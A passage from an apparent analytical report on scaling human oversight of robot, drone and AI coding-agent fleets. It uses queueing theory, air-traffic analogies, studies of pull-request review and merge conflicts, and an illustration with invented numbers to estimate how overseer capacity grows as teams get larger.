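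The two groups performed equally well on the main measures, which were victims found, victims missed and errors. Pairs who shared the robots reported a lower workload, mainly because the busier partner was less overloaded. But they talked for an average of 178 seconds per session, compared with 53 seconds for the other group. Among pairs who shared the robots, those who talked more made fewer errors, so some of the talking probably helped.

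Queueing theory explains why sharing a queue can help. Suppose two overseers each have their own queue of robots waiting for attention, and each is busy 80% of the time. In the basic model used earlier for controllers, a robot waits an average of four task lengths. If both overseers serve a single queue, the wait drops to 1.8 task lengths. Alternatively, they could keep the original wait and take on about 12% more work, so that two overseers handle about 2.2 times as much as one.

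Conversation could use up much of that gain. In Gao and colleagues' experiment, the extra talking took about 8% of each session, though people could partly continue working while they talked. In their simulations, sharing a fleet helped mainly when work was uneven. When they made one overseer up to six times slower, that person was busy about three times as long as their partner with separate fleets, but only about 1.5 times as long with a shared one. With evenly matched partners and a steady flow of work, separate fleets did about as well as a shared one.

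These experiments changed how two people divided a fleet but kept the numbers of people and robots fixed, so they cannot show what a third or fourth overseer would add. Gao and colleagues expected coordination to become harder in larger teams. Cummings and Mekdeci (2009), in *Modeling multiple human operators in the supervisory control of heterogeneous unmanned vehicles*, asked whether a team's effort equals the sum of its members' efforts. They tested teams of three, varying the team's structure and how often events occurred but not its size, and built a simulation that reproduced the results.

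### Several people supervising many drones

This problem matters to NASA and the FAA because delivery companies want a few people to supervise many drones. Researchers call this an "m:N" operation, with m overseers and N aircraft. *A Remote, Human-in-the-Loop Evaluation of a Multiple-Drone Delivery Operation*, a NASA study, examined whether automation could keep the workload manageable for people who supervised delivery drones together.

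Other studies look at how overseers transfer drones to one another. In *Streamlining Tactical Operator Handoffs During Multi-Vehicle Applications*, overseers could temporarily pass drones to one another when something went wrong, either manually or with help from software. *Operator Workload and Task Allocation in m:N Operational Architectures* examines how workload, trust and self-confidence affected how ten drone experts shared tasks. Both studies treat a transfer as a way to relieve a busy colleague. An air traffic controller, however, has to hand off an aircraft when it reaches the sector boundary, whether or not the transfer reduces anyone's workload.

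ASSURE (2021), the FAA's university research alliance for drones, studied how many drones one person could supervise. It distinguished loosely coupled tasks, in which the drones work mostly on their own, from tightly coupled tasks, in which they must work together. This distinction is a better starting point for planning a team than the number of drones alone. DroneLife (2026), a trade news site, reports a similar conclusion from a NASA-supported working group, which found that the need to communicate affected workload and performance more than the number of drones did. The group's lead scientist, Samantha Emerson, also mentioned the density of other air traffic and the size of the area each person monitors.

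If communication is the main burden, adding overseers could relieve it or make it worse. A second person can take half the calls from air traffic control or customers, but the two may then have to call each other. The working group's finding does not distinguish between these two kinds of communication.

### Reviewing the work of AI agents

Most of the recent evidence on people overseeing AI agents comes from software development. A coding agent usually submits its work as a pull request, a proposed change to a program. Someone normally reviews the change before merging it into the main version. These reviewers are overseers of a kind, though they check finished work instead of watching the agent as it runs.

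He, Agarwal and colleagues (2026), in *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review*, followed 802 developers at a software company whose technology chief had asked them to double their output of merged pull requests with AI. They compared early 2025 with April 2026:

| Measure | Early 2025 | April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Pull requests (early 2025 = 1) | 1 | 3.1 |
| People acting as reviewers (early 2025 = 1) | 1 | 1.5 |
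| Requests with any human review | 89% | 68% |
| Requests with a written human comment | 39% | 21% |
| Requests with an automated review | 19% | 84% |

The number of pull requests per reviewer doubled, and the company coped mostly by letting software do more of the reviewing. These figures do not show what happens when a company adds reviewers, because the number of pull requests, the tools and the review rules all changed at the same time.

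A rough check of the figures shows no sign of diminishing returns from adding reviewers. The share of requests with a written human comment fell by almost half, but the total number of requests tripled, so reviewers commented on about 1.7 times as many as before. This was slightly faster growth than in the number of reviewers, which rose 1.5 times, and the median reviewer still commented on about three requests a month. But if reviewers had unused time in 2025, they could have increased their output later even if coordination took more effort. Comments are also a poor measure of how closely someone has read the code.

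Code quality did not visibly decline. Developers reversed merged changes no more often than before, although He and colleagues warn that this measure misses many defects. Pull requests labeled as AI-authored took about 20% longer to go from first human review to merging than comparable ones.

Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026), in *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, measured the output of more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, a website where programmers store and share code. AI tools, including autonomous agents, increased recorded code changes by 180% but software releases by only 30%. The researchers attribute the difference to the later stages of production, where people still have to review, combine and release the work.

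The estimated elasticity of substitution between AI output and human effort is 0.25, so more of one is a poor replacement for the other. In a standard production model with this elasticity and equal weights on both, unlimited AI output would raise the total by only 26% if human effort stayed the same. Doubling both would double the total, which suggests that adding people would be valuable where human work is the bottleneck. But the standard model assumes this doubling and leaves out any time the added people would spend coordinating with one another.

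Surveys also point to a growing load. In *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (2026), 77.8% of 239 respondents said more pull requests had needed review since AI-authored ones became common in their projects. *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices* (2026) found no support for the idea that AI review tools eliminate the problem. Teams with many requests may adopt these tools because they are already overloaded, which would make the tools look less helpful than they are. About 14% of respondents had AI agents assign the reviewing to other agents, in which case a person oversees the agents reviewing the code as well as those writing it.

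Human review seems to be least common where automation is greatest. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) examined public code from 224 organizations that work on AI. Someone other than the author reviewed about 80% of the pull requests with no trace of AI, but fewer than 30% of those from contributors the study classes as "fleet operators". The rate for fleet operators was already about 50% in early 2024, before the researchers could detect any AI-written requests, so part of the gap reflects how these people or their projects already worked.

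### Transferring an agent to another overseer

Unlike a flight that crosses several sectors, an AI agent or robot can usually stay with the same overseer for its entire task, however many other overseers there are.

Some transfers still occur, for example at the end of a shift or when a colleague reviews the agent's work. The new overseer has to learn what the agent was asked to do, what it has done and what remains. Suppose a task needs 20 minutes of oversight and one transfer adds five. The extra work reduces each overseer's capacity by a fifth regardless of team size, so doubling the overseers still doubles the number of tasks they can handle.

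Returns diminish only if the number of transfers per task increases with the number of overseers. That would happen if drone overseers divided a city into ever smaller districts and handed off each drone at every border, which would cause the same losses as splitting air traffic control sectors. It could also happen in software if a company hired specialists in security, databases and design and required all of them to approve each change. The task above takes 25 minutes of people's time with one such approval and 40 minutes with four.

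### Agents that affect one another's work

Two agents can also interfere with each other even when neither changes overseers. In software, the most visible form is a merge conflict, in which two changes to the same code cannot be combined automatically. *AI Agent Pull Requests on GitHub* (Xu, Subramanian and Karthik, 2026) covers 33,596 pull requests by coding agents in 2,807 projects. About 79% of them were open at the same time as another agent's request in the same project.

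The researchers selected one pair of simultaneously open requests from each of 747 projects and tried to merge them. Among the pairs they could test, 19.8% of those from the same AI product conflicted, compared with 41.7% of those from different products. The second figure can't be treated as the rate for agents with different overseers, because one person can use two products and two people can use the same one. Only 122 projects had pairs from different products, and those projects may differ from the rest in other ways.

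The data are more useful for showing how interactions multiply. Twelve open requests form 66 pairs, and if 19.8% of these conflicted, there would be 13 merge conflicts. Twenty-four requests form 276 pairs, which at the same rate would produce 55 conflicts, about four times as many. Conflicts between aircraft in a fixed volume of airspace grow the same way. A busy project could have far fewer conflicts than this, because its agents may work on unrelated parts of the program and because the sample gave busy projects no more weight than quiet ones.

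Merge conflicts can take less coordination than conflicts between aircraft. The change that enters the main version first can stand, and the second agent or its overseer has to adapt, so the two sides don't need to discuss who is responsible. But in about 42% of the conflicts that Xu and colleagues found, one agent had deleted a file that another had modified, or two agents had created different versions of the same new file. In such cases the overseers may need to agree on what the program should do. Some changes also merge cleanly but fail when they run together, so the measured rates understate the problem.

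The best remedy is to divide work by dependency. One overseer can supervise all the agents changing the same component, just as one person can supervise two robots that have to push a box together. Overseers of software agents can often redraw these groups before work begins. Air traffic managers have less freedom, because conflicts will occur where two routes cross whichever controllers are responsible.

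This works until a group becomes too large for one person. If 24 agents have to work on one tightly connected component and an overseer can handle only 12, any division will leave some dependencies between the two halves. The overseers could reduce those dependencies by first agreeing on how the halves should connect, but someone has to design and maintain that agreement.

### The smallest useful share of work

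A sector is too small when aircraft leave before the team can do anything useful with them. An overseer's share of a fleet is counted in robots or agents rather than nautical miles or minutes, so the obvious minimum is one. A second person assigned to the same robot or agent may have little to do, though some machines need several people. Wang and colleagues noted in 2010 that a Predator military drone required a crew of three.

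For AI agents, the minimum depends mainly on how much an overseer must know to judge the work. Someone who spends an hour of an eight-hour day keeping up with a project has seven hours left for oversight. Each new overseer also adds seven hours, so the hour spent keeping up causes diminishing returns only when there are too few agents to fill everyone's time. If a project's agents need only 14 hours of attention a day, two people can provide it, and a third would spend an hour learning about the project and then have nothing to oversee.

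Dividing the agents' work into smaller pieces will not necessarily help. In *AgenticFlict*, Ogenrwot and Businge (2026) tested 107,026 agent-written pull requests that were still open or had closed without merging, and found that 27.7% conflicted with the main version of the program. The conflict rate rose from about 10% for changes of around two lines to nearly 30% for those of around 25 lines.

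At those rates, a dozen two-line changes would cause 1.2 merge conflicts on average, while one 25-line change would cause 0.3. The comparison is crude, because small changes may serve different purposes from large ones, and the sample excluded every request that merged successfully. Even so, a lower conflict rate per change can mean more conflicts overall. Each small change also needs its own review, much as each small sector needs its own handoff.

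### Pausing agents when overseers are busy

Controllers have to keep enough time free for sudden problems because an aircraft in flight cannot stop. Many software agents can wait for a decision when an overseer falls behind, and the worst result may be a delay. Robots on the ground can often wait too, but a hovering drone uses up its battery while it waits.

Pausing lets overseers work closer to full capacity. A person who spends 90% of their time on oversight instead of 80% can handle 12.5% more work, but the average wait more than doubles in the basic queueing model. Pausing also does not protect against mistakes that the agent has already made or that nobody notices in time. The gain is similar for every overseer, so it raises the whole team's capacity without changing how much the next person adds.

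Pausing agents can also prevent interactions. If two agents need to change the same file, one can wait until the other has finished. The overseers then have fewer merge conflicts to resolve, but the fleet completes less work per hour. Adding agents that spend most of their time waiting for one another increases output only slightly.

### An illustration with invented numbers

The following example uses assumed numbers to show how shared interactions could affect a team of overseers. Each overseer has 48 minutes an hour for oversight, the same as a controller at the 80% limit. Each agent needs three minutes of individual attention an hour. A fleet of 12 agents has 2.4 interactions an hour that need human attention, such as merge conflicts. An interaction takes five minutes if both agents have the same overseer. If they have different overseers, each overseer spends ten minutes on it, for a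 total of 20.

One overseer can supervise 12 agents, spending 36 minutes on the agents individually and 12 minutes on interactions between them. The table shows how many agents a larger team of overseers could supervise in two situations. In the first, new agents work on new parts of the program, so each agent has the same number of interactions per hour however large the fleet becomes. In the second, all the agents work on the same part and any two are equally likely to interact, so each agent has more interactions as the fleet grows.

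| Share of interactions that cross overseers | New parts: 4 overseers | New parts: 16 overseers | Same part: 4 overseers | Same part: 16 overseers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 48 agents | 192 agents | 33 agents | 77 agents |
| A quarter | 40 | 162 | 27 | 61 |
| Half | 35 | 140 | 24 | 52 |
| All | 27 | 110 | 20 | 42 |

When new agents work on new parts, sixteen overseers can supervise four times as many agents as four can, and the sixteenth overseer adds as much capacity as the fifth. This holds whatever share of interactions is between agents with different overseers. If all of them are, coordination reduces the number of agents each person can supervise from 12 to about 7.

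When all the agents work on the same part, returns diminish even if agents under different overseers never interact. Sixteen people can then supervise only 2.4 times as many agents as four people can, close to the factor of two that the square-root rule gives for sectors. Interactions between agents under different overseers reduce the totals further, but crowding causes most of the change in the curve's shape.

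In practice, the share of crossing interactions may grow with the team. If managers assign agents at random, it grows as it does for flights in flight-centric airspace. With new agents on new parts, two overseers could then supervise 17 agents, four could supervise 31 and sixteen could supervise 113. The number of agents per overseer falls from 8.7 to 7.0, but it can never fall below 6.9 because the share of crossing interactions cannot exceed 100%.

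The number of agents a team can supervise has a ceiling only if each added agent takes time from every overseer. Suppose that agents under different overseers never interact and new agents work on new parts, but each overseer spends 15 seconds an hour reading about every agent that someone else supervises. Four overseers could then supervise 40 agents, and sixteen could supervise 99. No team of any size could reach 192, because reading about that many agents would take all 48 minutes each overseer has per hour. If each overseer instead followed only the 20 outside agents most relevant to their own, the reading would take five minutes an hour, and sixteen overseers could supervise 172 agents.
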